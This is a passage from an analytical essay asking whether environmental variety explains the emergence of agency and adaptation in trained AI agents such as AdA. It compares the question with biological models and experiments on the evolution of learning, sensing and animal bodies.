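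Variety can matter even if memory and curriculum do too. An experiment that removes one factor shows that the agent needed it, but doesn't show that the others had no effect. To measure how the factors combine, researchers would have to vary them together. They could train agents on few or many tasks, with one trial or several per task, and with the rules visible or hidden, then test all the agents over several trials on the same new tasks. No published experiment at the scale of XLand has done this.

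Yang and colleagues found that LaMer, which trains across attempts, outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks, though not in every environment. Task variety can't explain this advantage, so training across attempts can matter even when the tasks stay the same.

Pretraining is harder to deal with, because a language model's success in a new game may have little to do with the games it practised on. A defender of the thesis can reply that the pretraining text is itself a very varied environment. That may be true, but then the thesis is hard to test with language models, because they are all pretrained on such text.

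### How much of agency adaptation covers

These abilities are central to agency if agency means adapting one's policy when the effects of one's actions change, but irrelevant if it means maintaining oneself. On either account, the experiments do not show agents choosing their own goals, because people set the goal or the winning condition in every case.

*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017) defends inferring complex information processing from flexible behaviour in animals. Flexible behaviour and complex nervous systems evolved together in vertebrates, molluscs and arthropods, independently in each group. This gives biologists some reason to expect complex information processing behind flexible behaviour in a fourth group.

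Trained networks have no comparable record. Fang and Rajan's network behaved like a planner but used a simpler method. The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposes a variation of Godfrey-Smith's thesis that allows for such cases. It separates the complexity of behaviour from that of the mechanism behind it, and either or both can be a response to a variable environment.

Some more demanding parts of agency have also appeared without much variety in goals. The Sokoban network learned to plan with the same goal in every puzzle, and researchers recovered a fairly accurate world model from an agent with only four goals. These results are more probable if planning and world models come from the difficulty of a task than if they come from the variety of its goals. (The Sokoban puzzles did differ in layout, so they don't rule out a role for varied worlds.)

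### When learning evolves

Evidence for the fourth premise has to come from outside machine learning. The closest parallel in biology is the question of why animals learn during their lives instead of relying on instinct. A lifetime corresponds to an episode, and natural selection to training.

*On the Evolution of Learning* summarises an influential 1991 proposal by the behavioural ecologist David Stephens that learning is an advantage when conditions change between generations but are regular within one. If conditions never change, animals can inherit the right behaviour and avoid the effort of learning it. Learning doesn't help when conditions are completely unpredictable either, because animals can't use past experience to predict the future.

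A small change to the left-or-right example gives the same result. Let the six trials be one animal's lifetime, with food equally likely to start on either side. Before each later trial, the food stays where it is with probability s, and otherwise a coin toss places it again. An animal that returns to the food's last position finds it with probability

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

while an animal that always goes left finds it half the time. Over the five later trials, learning adds 2.5s meals. If the brain tissue needed for learning costs as much energy as one meal provides, learning pays only when s is above 0.4. If the food is on the left in every generation and never moves, learning adds nothing and still costs one meal.

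In *Information theory, predictability, and the emergence of complex life*, Seoane and Solé (2017) describe a similar trade-off with agents that guess the digits in a string of zeros and ones. Each guess costs c and each correct guess earns r, so an agent survives if its share of correct guesses is above c/r. If c/r is 0.7 and the digits alternate, an agent that ignores their order is right half the time and dies out, while one that has learned the pattern is always right and survives. In a random string, an agent that looks for patterns spends resources on equipment that finds nothing. A random environment is as varied as possible but gives no advantage to prediction, so variety favours learning only when it has some regularity.

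Simulations of evolution broadly support Stephens, with a qualification. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated populations of 1,000 foragers, each with a ten-node network that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as its colour. The cue that marked the best food changed every generation, every ten generations or every hundred. At the start of life, a forager could spend time sampling food and adjusting four of its network's connections, which left less time for eating. Foragers passed on the connections they were born with, their learning rate and the length of their learning period, with mutations, but not what they had learned.

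In Kozielska and Weissing's model, efficient learning evolved readily, but was less likely to evolve when the environment was nearly constant or when lives were too short to make up for the time spent learning. Once it evolved, the size and frequency of environmental changes had little effect on how long the animals learned or how well they performed afterwards. Lifespan mattered more, as episode length did for the networks of Lange and Sprekeler. If this holds more widely, a certain amount of change is needed to make learning worthwhile, but further change does not keep producing better learners. The learning rule was also built into the model, so evolution could adjust the rule and how much the animals used it, but the rule itself did not have to evolve.

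Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), turned the environmental complexity thesis into a mathematical model, using the example of a jellyfish that may or may not be near a predator. It can flee all the time, which is safe but wastes energy, or it can use a sensor and flee only when it detects something. Using the sensor is better if

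γ(1 − F) − M > κy

where F is how often the jellyfish flees from nothing, M is the share of predators it misses, y is the quality of the sensor and κ is the cost of that quality. Complexity, γ, is the total cost of needless fleeing divided by the total cost of missing predators. It is close to 1 when both mistakes matter about equally, and close to 0 when only predators matter.

With γ = 0.5, κ = 0.1 and a poor sensor of quality 1.2, the sensor costs 0.12. A jellyfish that misses 27 per cent of predators, and flees 27 per cent of the time when there is no predator, gains only about 0.09 from the sensor and would do better to flee all the time. A nervous jellyfish that flees half the time when there is no predator, but misses only 11.5 per cent of predators, gains 0.135, which is more than the sensor costs. A bias that suits the regular danger from predators can therefore make a poor sensor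 useful.

Complexity makes it easier for cognition to get started in this model, as the thesis implies, but regularity can promote cognition too. If predators become deadlier, a species with good sensors will evolve better ones, while a species with poor sensors may go back to fleeing all the time. The same change in the environment can increase cognition or eliminate it, depending on what has already evolved. The model concerns sensing and assumes that the animals do not learn. Its measure of complexity also depends on how much the different outcomes matter, so adding more kinds of harmless fish to the sea would not raise it.

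The outcome can also depend on how fast populations adapt. In the simulations of *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (2019), fast-adapting populations kept adapting to the current environment. Slow-adapting populations could not keep up, and evolved a flexible response that worked across all the environments and gave higher fitness in the long run. Training algorithms for adaptive agents resemble the slow populations, because they make small changes to the weights after a batch of different tasks. If an algorithm instead trained the network on each task until it mastered that task, the same variety of tasks could produce a series of specialists.

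*Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* (2011) describes models in which the agents that best predict the results of their actions lose to less accurate ones. The accurate agents adjust too closely to present conditions and fail to follow the long-term average. A changing environment therefore does not always select for the abilities associated with agency.

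These are all models. Direct evidence is scarce because comparisons between species rely on guesses about the conditions their ancestors faced, as *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) points out. Theorists also mean different things by "change". Fruit flies allow a more direct test because researchers can control their environment for many generations. Dunlap and Stephens varied how reliably odour and colour predicted consequences for the flies, in an experiment reported by the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2014). Some populations evolved to learn better about odour than colour, and others the reverse, as the researchers' model predicted. This is good evidence that reliability shapes what animals learn about, but it doesn't show how learning begins, since fruit flies could already learn.

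### Bodies that make learning easier

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether complex environments produce better learners. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) let the bodies of simulated animals evolve while each animal learned to control its body by reinforcement learning. In the simplest of three environments, the animals had to cross flat ground. In the next, they crossed hills, steps and rubble that a program rearranged for every episode. In the most complex, they also had to push a box to a target over this kind of ground.

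Each run began with 576 animals with random bodies, made of a head and jointed limbs. Every animal practised for five million steps, and its fitness was its average reward at the end. The program then repeatedly drew four animals at random, copied the body of the fittest with a mutation, and removed the oldest animal in the population. Each offspring inherited only the body and had to learn to move from scratch. A run tested about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations, and Gupta and colleagues did three runs per environment.

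Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, five times each. The tasks included patrolling between points, climbing a slope, escaping from a hilly area and moving a ball. Bodies from the most complex environment did better than bodies from flat ground in seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from rough ground without the box did better than those from flat ground in five of the six tasks that did not involve moving an object, and about as well in the two that did. When training was cut to one million steps, bodies from both complex environments did better than those from flat ground in all eight tasks. Only the bodies carried over from the original environments, so the advantage must have come from them.

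This is evidence that a more complex environment can produce animals that learn new things faster. But the complex environments were harder as well as more varied, and Gupta and colleagues explain the result by the difficulty. An animal that has to master more skills in the same number of steps benefits more from a body that is stable and uses little energy, and such a body also helps in other tasks. A comparison with animals from a single difficult landscape that never changed would show how much the variety added.

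The time needed to reach a fixed level of skill also halved within ten generations in all three environments, including flat ground. Selection for good final performance was therefore enough to make learning faster, even without varied terrain. The same reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted every animal's weights, so the animals' way of learning never evolved. The experiment supports a link between complex environments and ease of learning, but it does not show that complex environments produce agency or in-context adaptation.

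### What designers supply and evolution has to build

Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, raise a problem for any attempt to explain agency by the environment. An animal can respond to trees and predators only if it has a body that senses and acts on that scale, and such bodies are rare. Multicellular life evolved at least 13 times, or 25 by some counts, but only the animal line led to large creatures that move freely. The other lines include plants and fungi, which also live in complex environments.

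Keijzer and Arnellos suggest that the animal body began with sheets of cells that contract together. Squirting water out of a soft, balloon-like body requires many cells to coordinate, and early nervous systems may have evolved to make this possible. The same tissue would have made the animal sensitive to pressure from outside. On this view, internal coordination came first and gave animals access to the complexity around them. Keijzer and Arnellos consider this compatible with Godfrey-Smith's thesis, but think it challenges the thesis's explanation of how animal cognition began. In later work with other researchers, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes between two roles of early nervous systems, coordinating the body and linking the senses to action.

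AdA's designers gave it a camera, a set of movements and a memory. Every version of the agent had some form of memory before training began, so the experiments could not show how an agent comes to have one, however varied XLand was.

Designers also supply several conditions that nature provides less reliably. A trained agent receives a numerical score for its performance, often within seconds. The world returns to its starting state after each trial, so a mistake can ruin at most one trial, while an animal that eats the wrong berry may die. AdA's curriculum also filtered out most tasks that were too easy or too hard. Natural selection does not filter problems by difficulty, and an animal may die from one that is too hard.

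One reply is that evolution also works under fixed conditions. Organisms do not choose the laws of physics or the fact that survival of traits depends on reproduction, and each generation starts with a body that selection has already shaped. Seasons, daily cycles and repeated visits to the same feeding ground give animals something like repeated trials. So AdA's training is not irrelevant to nature just because someone set its conditions.

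This reply answers the objection that the experiments are artificial, but it supports only the conditional claim that hidden variation can favour adaptation where agents already have memory, feedback and recurring problems. Stephens's theory, the simulated foragers and the AI experiments all support this claim. The reply does not show that variety produces memory or feedback, because the experiments include both from the start, whereas evolution had to produce them.

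The reply is weakest on goals. Selection for reproduction does not specify what an animal wants. Hunger, fear and curiosity had to evolve, and they can lead an animal to act in ways that don't help it reproduce. AdA, by contrast, is given its goal as part of its input at every step. Even if its adaptation resembles an animal's, its training could not show how varied environments would lead an agent to have one goal rather than another.

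The comparison with evolution matters less for other AI systems, because their developers supply much the same things as AdA's developers did. Language-model agents come with a memory, and their developers often train them with rewards on tasks the agents can repeat. The fourth premise then only has to hold from one training set-up to another. The results from bandits, mazes, robot hands and language models make that plausible for adaptation, but the Alchemy results show that training can fail to produce it even when the usual ingredients are present. Adaptation is least certain in systems whose developers never arranged for repeated trials, because the argument by Ortega and colleagues that these could also learn to adapt is purely theoretical.
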